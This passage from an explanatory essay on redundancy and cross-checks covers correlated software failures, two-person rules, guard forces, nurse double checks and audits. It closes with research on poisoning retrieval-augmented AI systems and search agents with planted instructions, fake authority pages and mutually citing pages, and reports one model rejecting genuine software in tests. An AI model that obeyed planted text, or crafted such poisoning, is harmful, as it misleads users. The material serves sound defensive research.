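Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on 10% of the hard inputs and none of the others. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01%. The actual rate is 0.1%, ten times higher, because once one program has failed, the input must be hard, and the second program has a 10% chance of failing instead of 1%. Han's model of AI verifiers works the same way.

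The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They calculated the effect of uneven difficulty in a hypothetical case where the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but 17 under their model. And if more than half of all programs would fail on some input, adding programs to the vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it, the same reversal as in Condorcet's theorem.

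### Making the teams work differently

The Eckhardt and Lee model assumes that every team works in much the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the joint failure rate for one program from method A and one from method B is:

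joint failure rate = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If A's hard tenth of inputs doesn't overlap with B's, the two programs never fail together, which is better than independence. If half of the hard inputs are common to both, the joint failure rate is 0.05%, which is five times what independence predicts but half the rate for two programs made by the same method. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended the result to hardware.

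There is little evidence that engineers can count on negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment. They found a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as "rather a contrived one". The methods also have to be good as well as different, because if method B's programs fail much more often than method A's, a pair with one program from each can do worse than two from A.

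The benefit is clearest when either program can shut down the plant by itself, which is a veto rule. Littlewood and Miller proved that when methods are equally good on average, spreading the programs evenly across them gives the best results, other things being equal. But Littlewood and colleagues note that in a two-out-of-three majority vote, three programs written using different methods can do worse than three written using the same method, even if all the programs have the same individual failure rate. This can happen when each pair of methods shares a different weakness, so that two programs often fail together and outvote the third.

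Keeping teams apart also makes some mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340, although their certification didn't rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Such mistakes would affect every version.

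### Three ordinary programs or one good one?

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that N-version programming had been given an unfairly bad name because the versions did not fail independently. He thought that a company with enough money for three programs would usually get a more reliable system from three of ordinary quality than from spending it all on a single state-of-the-art program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) examine his argument in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*.

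The data from the 27 programs partly support him. Averaged over every possible trio, a two-out-of-three vote failed on about 37 cases in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold, so shared mistakes removed most of the theoretical benefit but still left a large one.

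A single program also gets harder to improve as it becomes more reliable, because testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing one such fault makes very little difference to reliability.

Hatton also expected diversity to become more valuable as programs got better, but the evidence is mixed. Littlewood and colleagues imitated a better development process by removing the worst of the 27 programs one by one. The advantage of voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold at first, then rose unevenly to as much as 92-fold. In the NASA data, voting helped less when single programs were more reliable. It was 64 times better under conditions where they failed about 0.6% of the time, but only twice as good where they failed about 0.004% of the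 time. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, so Hatton may be right about many projects, but developers can't assume he is right about their own.

Individual trios varied around the average, and some were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Six of the 27 programs never failed. A buyer who knew which six would not need a vote, but buyers usually don't know, so using three versions gives them some protection against having bought a bad one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a specification now that large language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

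### When an attacker chooses the input

All these failure rates depend on how the inputs are chosen. Knight and Leveson generated theirs at random, using what engineers at Boeing considered a realistic profile for the task, and Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over inputs drawn at random from normal use. An attacker has no reason to choose inputs that are representative of normal use.

In the example where a tenth of inputs are hard, 0.1% of random inputs get past two programs that each have a veto. An attacker who can recognise the hard inputs and sends only those gets past both programs 1% of the time, which is as often as random inputs get past one program.

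Anyone who could run the same million tests on the average trio would find about 37 inputs that make the vote fail, and would need only one of them to cause a failure deliberately. Yet most operators would find a failure rate of 37 in a million reassuring.

The advice to use different methods still applies, because an input that exploits a mistake in geometry may not affect a program that solves the problem without measuring angles. But even with a negative covariance, a few inputs may defeat both methods. How hard they are to find depends partly on how many attempts the attacker can make and how much time or risk each one involves. Knight and Leveson used fifteen computers between May and September 1984 to run their million cases, whereas a forger who has to try his emails on a real accounts department is likely to attract attention after a few attempts.

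## Do double checks work in human institutions?

The engineers' results for backup equipment are only a starting point for banks, hospitals and guard forces, because people, unlike pumps, can take bribes or slack off when someone else is doing the same job. But people can also notice things that nobody told them to look for, and many of their institutions developed in response to deliberate deceit.

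### How institutions divide a decision

The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to do a particular dangerous task alone. Two authorised people must be present and either can refuse, so it is a veto rule with two checkers. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, notes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that the rule is routine in handling nuclear weapons, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use three people. The rule protects against a lone insider, someone with legitimate access who has decided to misuse it, or whom an outsider has tricked, bribed or threatened.

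Companies use *separation of duties* to stop employees from stealing through the accounts. One person adds suppliers to the company's list, another approves invoices, and a third compares the bank statement with the books. An employee who invents a supplier needs a colleague's approval before any money leaves. Unlike the two people in a weapons store, these employees do different jobs and see different documents. A forged invoice may look genuine to the person who approves it but not match any delivery record.

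Neither arrangement helps much if the people at the top want the false answer, because everyone involved works for them. In an *outside audit*, a checker from another organisation tells investors or a regulator whether the company's own account is true.

The independence of these checkers depends on what they know, what they stand to gain and who can give them orders. An auditor who would lose a client by reporting problems has a reason not to find any. If one manager can tell both signatories to sign, the second signature adds very little protection.

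Threats can defeat a two-person rule even when both people are honest. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault would open only if two managers worked together. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe how the thieves came to the managers' homes dressed as policemen, kidnapped their families and forced both men to help. Because of the rule, the thieves had to carry out two kidnappings instead of one, and they were able to do so.

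Insiders also work together of their own accord. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about a tenth of the crimes involved a conspiracy of insiders. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, most called a single insider a highly credible threat and none said the same of a group of insiders.

### Can more guards make a site less secure?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear sites needed more guards. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. The new guards might include insider threats, each guard might leave the work to the others, and managers who felt safer might take bigger risks. He concluded only that adding guards might not help, not that guard forces should stay as they were.

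Sagan used aircraft engines to illustrate the danger from insiders, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. He supposed that 40% of engine failures also knock out every other engine, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, a single-engine plane loses all power on one flight in 1,000. A second engine lowers that to about 0.8 in 1,000, but a third raises it to 1.2, because there are now three engines that could fail in a way that disables the others.

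A guard who works for the attackers may do the same kind of damage. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an insider, the chance that at least one is an insider is 5% in a force of five and 18% in a force of 20. In 1984, after death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, officials added guards at her residence. Two guards, one a long-standing favourite of hers and one newly added, then conspired to kill her. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

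These facts show that guards can be the threat, but not that adding guards usually makes things worse. The favourite was already close enough to Gandhi to kill her without help. We can learn little from the 41% about the risk from each new guard unless we also know how many of the people with access were guards.

Bunn replied that a bigger force can also be better able to contain an insider. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one turncoat among 20 guards should make little difference. A larger force also has enough people to apply the two-person rule to critical jobs.

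That rule works better if the guards cannot choose their partners. Sagan said in a panel discussion from CISAC (2017), Stanford's centre for international security, that Gandhi's killers had conspired to be on duty together. If two guards in a force of 200 are conspirators, a lottery will pair one with the other in about one of every 200 shifts, but guards who arrange their own shifts can be paired whenever they like.

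Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* turns Sagan's argument into a computer simulation. It starts with eight guards at sites that need ten, and administrators keep hiring as long as security seems too low. They can adequately supervise ten guards. As the force grows past ten, infiltration becomes more likely, security falls, and the administrators hire even more guards. Security holds up much better when supervision grows with the force. The simulation supports a warning against hiring faster than an organisation can supervise, but its numbers are assumptions, so it cannot show how often this happens.

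### When each guard relies on the others

Sagan called the second problem "social shirking". It is similar to what psychologists call the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act when others present might do so. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried versions in which each new guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15%, or by 5%, of its current value. He also tried a model in which a lone guard is only 10% effective and each additional guard at first makes the others more effective.

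The choice of assumption greatly affects the chance that a guard force stops an attack. The table gives that chance under each assumption, if the guards act separately and one success is enough.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Reduce by 15% | Reduce by 5% | Improve at first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
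| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |

Bunn thought Sagan's subtraction implausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't believe that the sixth guard makes the other five useless. But he had no public data for choosing between the other curves. Sagan said in the CISAC discussion that their exchange had been theoretical and had made them realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders.

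Some cases fit the idea of shirking. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. The design researcher Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspected that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers. It may also have survived because the reviewers were looking at the same drawings, in which case a smaller group would have missed it too.

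Clearer evidence comes from the investigation of Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009. Before the attack, two offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism task force knew that he had been writing to a suspected terrorist. Neither monitored his messages because each believed that the other was doing so, a mistake that a single office could not have made. Bunn and Sagan blame poor information systems and misunderstandings between the offices, so a second checker can be worse than none even when nobody is lazy.

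In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, shirking wasted guards and made the damage from infiltration worse by leading administrators to hire more guards, but it did not make security collapse on its own. *Redundancy and Reliability* gives a mathematical model in which people rely on each other so much that a more redundant system becomes less reliable. Which result applies to a real team probably depends on whether anyone can tell who did the work. An unlocked gate shows which guard failed to check it if each guard has their own gate, but not if both are responsible for both gates.

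### Spending the extra safety

A second safeguard may also encourage people to rely on it when it won't work. Farnam Street quotes an account of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the first seal slow to close. Four senior managers at the company that built the booster had favoured a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, which stiffened in the cold along with the first.

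Many people explain the launch decision differently, blaming pressure to fly on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's procedures had made it normal to go ahead with risky launches unless someone could prove they were unsafe, and the engineers who gave the warning lacked the data to do so. All of these may have contributed. The managers' statements show that the backup influenced them, but we cannot tell from one disaster how often backups have this effect.

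In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, managers who felt secure opened more dangerous facilities until the guards were stretched again. This did not by itself make the system backfire, but it used up the safety margin the new guards had provided. A company could do the same by adding a second approver for payments and then raising the limit on what the two can approve. Whether the company is safer depends on how far it raises the limit.

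Adding guards is most likely to help where there are too few. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack, because they would be hopelessly outgunned and expected their colleagues to run too. Bunn argued that guards would be more willing to fight in a force big enough to win, so new guards could make the existing ones more effective. He also pointed out that if a force can already beat three attackers, extra guards may make no difference against three but may enable it to beat ten.

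How a site puts more guards on duty also matters. Some evidence, mostly from interviews, suggests that plants responded to stricter security orders after 2001 by making existing guards work longer hours, hiring in a hurry and holding down pay. A site that does this may have more guards on duty, but they may be less reliable because they are vetted less carefully, get less rest and have lower morale.

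### The second nurse

Hospitals carry out far more double checks than nuclear sites, so researchers can count the results. Usually, two nurses confirm the patient, the drug and the dose before one of them gives the drug. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 85% of the hospitals that answered required this for medicines given into a vein, and 83% for children's doses. These checks deal with accidents, which should be easier to catch than deception, because normally nobody is trying to mislead the nurses.

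The benefit of double checks has been hard to find. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The second checker reduced errors by 29%, or about one for every 1,200 double checks, and the researchers doubted that this made much clinical difference. If the second nurse had caught nine in ten errors independently of the first, errors should have fallen by close to 90%.

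A later systematic review of such studies by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. Most of the studies that compared the two did not define an independent double check or investigate how often nurses made one. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* describes the same review as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. That is too strong, because a lack of good evidence for a benefit does not show that there is none.

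*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses follow or skip the procedure, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose herself before comparing answers. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" and the second checks whether she agrees. The second nurse may still catch a glaring mistake, but she already has a number in mind and a colleague who expects her to agree, which puts her under a small version of the pressure to conform found in groups.

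*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) measured how often each kind of check happens. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to identify errors.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check on 36 of them (1%), a primed check on 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none on the other 6.5%. Across the 3,563 doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty range was 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study found no clear benefit.

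The results were better when nurses chose whether to double-check. Policy did not require a double check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses double-checked about a quarter of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps nurses asked for help when they had doubts, and the second nurse looked harder as a result. Or careful nurses may ask for checks more often and would have made fewer mistakes anyway. An observational study cannot easily separate these explanations, and 36 independent checks are too few to show how well independent checking works.

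Staff in a simulated hospital room did even less of the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the median participant carried out one of the seven items in the double check. The most common item was checking the dose, which 48% did. The review of nurses' adherence lists common obstacles such as interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers are often the ones who bypass a safeguard, because it gets in the way of finishing the job.

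A primed check would be even weaker against deliberate manipulation. If someone had altered a prescription, the second nurse would hear the false dose from a colleague she trusts. Even a nurse checking independently would have to look beyond the altered prescription, for instance by considering whether the dose made sense for that child or calling the prescribing doctor.

### Changing who pays the auditor

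From 1996, the most polluting industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. The plants had a strong reason to want false results and were in a position to buy them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied the private firms that carried out many of these audits.

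The system had several formal protections. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing a false report. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

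With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement, covering 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees and the worst quarter received 35,000.

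Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were perhaps less likely to attract attention than a much lower one. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

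The same audit firm told the truth more often when the plant could neither choose nor pay it and someone might repeat its measurements, so the new system did not work by finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two.

The changes were introduced together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depended on the others. Without repeated readings, a plant could undermine higher pay by offering a bribe. Repeated readings would do little if auditors still won business through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the sampling. Because auditors had more to lose under the new system, bribing them became more expensive for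 a plant, but not impossible.

The trial also lasted only two years, and its results may not carry over to other industries or countries. Plants still knew when the auditor was coming and could clean up for the day. The colleges that repeated the readings also did most of the final pollution survey, so the findings depend on the colleges' honesty. But the colleges never audited these plants commercially, and they surveyed both groups of plants, so dishonesty would explain the fall in emissions only if they had favoured one group over the other.

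### Looking behind the procedure

The Gujarat rules and the children's hospital's policy both looked effective on paper. Researchers found the weaknesses by repeating the measurements in Gujarat and watching the nurses at the hospital. Testing also exposed weaknesses in tamper-evident seals, which are meant to show whether anyone has opened a container. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types in common use, in which testers defeated every one without the normal inspection detecting it. They took about five minutes on average and used materials from a hardware store.

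A reviewer may also mistake existing records for an independent check. The counterterrorism official who looked into Hasan relied on his Army evaluations, which were all positive. Hasan's supervisors had seen alarming behaviour, but a bad evaluation would have caused them trouble when the Army was short of officers. Consulting several such evaluations adds little if every supervisor had the same reason to be lenient, much as several intelligence reports provide no more evidence than one if they all repeat the same informant.

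Realistic tests can reveal such problems, but people may behave differently when they know a test is under way. American nuclear sites stage mock attacks with equipment similar to laser tag, and Bunn suggested using the results to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. He also warned that guards know when an exercise is happening, so they are likely to stop shirking for the day. The repeat visits in Gujarat largely avoided this problem, because auditors knew that the colleges would repeat a fifth of their readings but not which ones.

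## How many corrupted sources can a cross-check survive?

The regulator in Gujarat could not know in advance how many of its auditors would take a bribe. Computer scientists simplify the problem by assuming a limit on the number of liars, then asking how many sources it takes to outvote them. They assume the liars can say anything and plan it together, so the results hold against an attacker as well as against accidents, provided the number of liars stays within the limit.

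### When somebody trustworthy counts the votes

Suppose the accounts clerk asks n sources whether a supplier has changed banks, and she counts the answers herself. At most f of the sources lie, and the others know the truth and tell her. She accepts the change if at least m sources confirm it.

Suppose f of n sources lie, and the cross-check accepts a change when at least m sources report it. The threshold m must be larger than f, or the liars could push through a false change by themselves. The n − f honest sources must number at least m, or the liars could block a real change by denying it. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2f + 1, so a cross-check needs three sources to survive one liar, five to survive two and seven to survive three. The two-out-of-three vote in triple modular redundancy is the smallest case.

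If at most f sources are corrupted and any source can veto a change, f + 1 sources are enough to stop false changes, because at least one of them is honest. However, any corrupted source can also block genuine changes.

The calculation assumes that honest sources are right. A source that repeats a falsehood in good faith does as much damage as one that lies, so f, the number of corrupted sources, has to include every source the attacker has fooled. If a forged letter convinces three sources out of five, a majority vote confirms the forgery even though none of the sources lied.

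### When the participants have to agree among themselves

Many systems have no trusted record-keeper. In a group of computers that each keep a copy of the same records, every machine has to decide what to do based on the messages it receives, and a corrupted machine can send contradictory messages to different neighbours.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described this as a problem about generals. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who can then send messages to each other. Some of these people are traitors, possibly including the commander. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

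1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

With three generals and one traitor, no procedure can do this. Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why by comparing two situations. In the first, a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first, "he said retreat". The first lieutenant must attack, or he breaks the second condition. In the other, the commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second honestly reports, "he said retreat".

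The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to do the same thing in both, which is to attack. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to obey his order to retreat. When the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things, which breaks the first condition.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If one lieutenant is a traitor, the other two each hear the true order twice and a false one at most once. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

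In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to survive f traitors, so seven for two traitors and ten for three. According to Lamport's note on the history of *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Shostak devised the method for four computers and Pease extended it to any number.

These figures apply to unsigned messages. If the commander signs his orders in a way that nobody can forge, even three generals can cope with one traitor. A treacherous lieutenant cannot claim to have received a different order, because he has no signed copy of it. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants can compare them, see that he is a traitor and fall back on an order they agreed beforehand, such as retreat.

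Signatures only help the lieutenants agree on what the commander said. A treacherous commander can still sign the same disastrous order for everybody, and all the loyal lieutenants will obey it. A group that wants to find out whether a claim is true has to collect reports from several sources and vote on them. Signatures ensure that everyone votes on the same reports, but the honest sources still have to outnumber the liars, so the group needs at least 2f + 1 sources to tolerate f liars.

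### Answering from each document separately

An AI system that answers questions from web pages or company files faces a similar problem. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program finds the passages that seem most relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer based on them. The standard design puts all the passages into the model's input together, so one malicious passage can affect how the model treats the others, for example if it contains an instruction to ignore them.

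*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only one of the answers. A program then combines the answers.

Combining the answers is easy for multiple-choice questions, where a majority vote is enough. Free text is harder, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One of the two methods that Xiang and colleagues devised counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword and discards the rare keywords. The model then writes a final answer from the rest, without seeing the passages again.

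For short questions, the program kept a keyword if it appeared in at least a fifth of the answers, with the required number capped at three. Answers of "I don't know" didn't count. Suppose ten passages about the world's highest mountain all produce answers, and one is poisoned to say "Fuji". A keyword needs two appearances and "Fuji" has one, so the program drops it. But if only five passages produce answers, one appearance is enough, and "Fuji" reaches the final step.

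Because a single passage has so little influence, Xiang and colleagues could work out every final answer that an attacker might cause. They called a question certified if all those answers were correct. They assumed the attacker knew every detail of the defence and could write anything in the poisoned passage and place it anywhere in the ranking. The table shows their results for a small model, Mistral-7B, on 100 questions about recent news, with one of ten passages corrupted.

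| | No attack | False facts planted | Malicious instructions planted | Guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard RAG | 69% | 16% | 5% | none |
| RobustRAG, keyword method | 71% | 72% | 72% | 38% |

The defence worked very well against the two attacks tested. Its accuracy against the best possible attack is unknown, but would be between 38% and 72%. Guaranteed accuracy ranged from 26% to 38% on short-answer questions, across two models and two sets of questions, and was around 70% on multiple-choice questions.

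The guarantee also shrinks as the attacker controls more passages, and it reached zero when he controlled five of the ten. He may need far fewer in practice. Xiang and colleagues point out that the useful honest passages have to outnumber the malicious ones, and many search results don't answer the question. If only two of the ten passages are useful and honest, two malicious ones are enough to make a reliable answer impossible.

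When there was no attack, RobustRAG had little effect on accuracy for most short questions, although one version lost seven points. Performance fell more on longer writing. On short biographies, which another AI model scored out of 100, Mistral-7B's score dropped from 78 to between 63 and 71, depending on the method. Answers also took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long. A model that sees one passage at a time cannot easily answer a question that requires facts from two. Showing it larger groups of passages helps, but each poisoned passage then spoils a larger share of the answers.

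### Keeping more of the accuracy

Later defences try to avoid reducing documents to keywords. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately, but then uses a second model to look for contradictions between the answers. A program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the language model reads that whole set to write its final answer. If two sets are equally large, the program picks the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher, because an attacker should find it harder to get a page to the top.

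ReliabilityRAG recovers most of the lost quality. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, standard RAG scored 81 on biographies without an attack and 10 when the last document contained malicious instructions. RobustRAG scored 61 in both cases, while ReliabilityRAG scored 80 without the attack and 79 with it. On the news questions, putting the attack in the top document cut standard RAG's accuracy from 77% to 49%, RobustRAG's from 71% to 68%, and ReliabilityRAG's from 76% to 70%.

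The guarantee is less reassuring than these results. If the contradiction detector never makes a mistake, the method recovers exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority. With an imperfect detector, the theorem covers only attacks on up to a fifth of the documents, and only when there are enough documents. It also requires the detector's error rates to stay below certain limits. With two corrupted documents out of ten, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of pairs of honest answers, and this limit gets stricter as the number of honest documents grows. The detector that Shen and colleagues used makes errors on about 9% of cases in a standard test. The condition may still hold, because that figure includes errors of every kind and short answers may be easier to compare, but the test result does not establish that it does.

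*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small combinations of documents and chooses one that is close in meaning to more than half of the others. When 20% of the retrieved texts were poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time.

Tan and colleagues' guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to be free of poison, which is stricter than requiring more than half of the documents to be clean. Ten documents make 45 pairs. Two poisoned documents leave 28 clean pairs, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. The guarantee is also weaker than Xiang and colleagues', because it limits how far the poison can shift the combined meaning of the selected texts but doesn't ensure that the final answer is correct.

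### One liar with many names

All of these guarantees depend on the number of corrupted sources, which an attacker may be able to choose. If opening an account or publishing a web page costs almost nothing, an attacker who faces a thousand honest sources can create a thousand and one false ones. Douceur described this in 2002 as a *Sybil attack*, in which one participant creates many identities. Formulas of the form 2f + 1 don't help against it, because the attacker can match every new honest source with a new false one.

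The developers of these defences reply that the attackers they consider can't flood the results so easily. Tan and colleagues argue that poisoning a large share of a database would be too expensive. Shen and colleagues rely on search engines, whose operators have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings. These are reasonable arguments about how often such an attack will succeed, but they don't address what happens when one does.

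Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested this on 13 AI models. They gave each model a search tool and 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The tool returned ten Google results, but the researchers had replaced the top one or the top three with pages they wrote to promote a particular brand. An attack succeeded if the model recommended that brand.

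Hiding text in a page or in its search summary rarely worked. Three other attacks were much more successful. The first used a single page that seemed to come from an official institution. The second used three seemingly unconnected pages, such as ones from an institution, a news site and a forum, that all supported the same brand. In the third, a review cited the institution's page and a forum post cited both.

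| Model | All attacks | One fake authority | Three separate pages | Three pages citing each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
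| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

In every attack, at least seven of the ten results were genuine, so the attacker was well short of a majority. But these models read all the results together and don't count how many support each answer. The genuine pages may also have recommended several different products, in which case three pages that all named one brand would have been the largest group that agreed.

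Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of different supporting sources grew. Repeating one source made no difference, nor did its position in the results. The models therefore had some protection against plain repetition, but an attacker could get round it by making each page look different. Attacks using pages that cited each other succeeded 37% of the time on average, compared with 25% for separate pages, even though the citations should have been a warning that the pages were not independent. The chain of citing pages included a fake institution, which may explain part of the difference.

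In 15% of the failed attacks, the citing pages still moved the answer noticeably towards their brand without getting it recommended. Asking a model to check its own work might not reveal this, because models rated answers distorted by successful attacks more highly than an outside AI judge did.

Warning the models in their instructions to examine and compare sources made attacks less successful but did not stop them. The software around a model also mattered. OpenClaw, a popular agent program, protected two of the models better but made Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable to fake institutions. The table is therefore a poor guide to how any particular product will behave.

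A model that resists planted pages can also raise false alarms. In a smaller test, users asked about add-ons for AI agents, and a recommendation amounted to a command to install one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine program, in eight of ten cases with no attack. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted fake add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several planted sources supported them.

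### Can the text show where it came from?

A defender might hope to recognise one author behind many pages by how similar the pages are. Two recent defences use agreement between documents in nearly opposite ways. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) run each document through a separate language model, measure how it changes the model's internal activity, and discard the documents whose effects differ most from the majority's. They prove that this removes every poisoned document if fewer than half of the documents are poisoned and the poisoned ones differ enough from the honest ones by this measure, but they do not claim that every false document will differ that much.

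*GuardRAG* (2026) instead groups similar documents and removes groups that look suspicious, on the theory that poisoned documents tend to share a pattern. The paper acknowledges that honest documents that agree closely can look much like a coordinated attack, and that a few poisoned documents may not form a visible pattern.

Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method that uses only the content of reports can always tell copies of one source from independent sources that agree.

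Suppose each source is right 80% of the time, and before hearing from anyone, the clerk thinks the supplier is as likely to have changed banks as not. One confirmation should make her 80% sure that it has. A second, independent confirmation should make her 94% sure. But if the second source only repeated the first, she should still be 80% sure. The two messages may be identical in both cases, so reading them more carefully will not tell her which figure is right.

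Bara calls a report an *epistemic Sybil* if it adds no information about the question beyond what earlier reports provided. It may have a different author, different wording and even different arguments. It may also be written with no intent to deceive, as when several analysts base their reports on the same credit rating.

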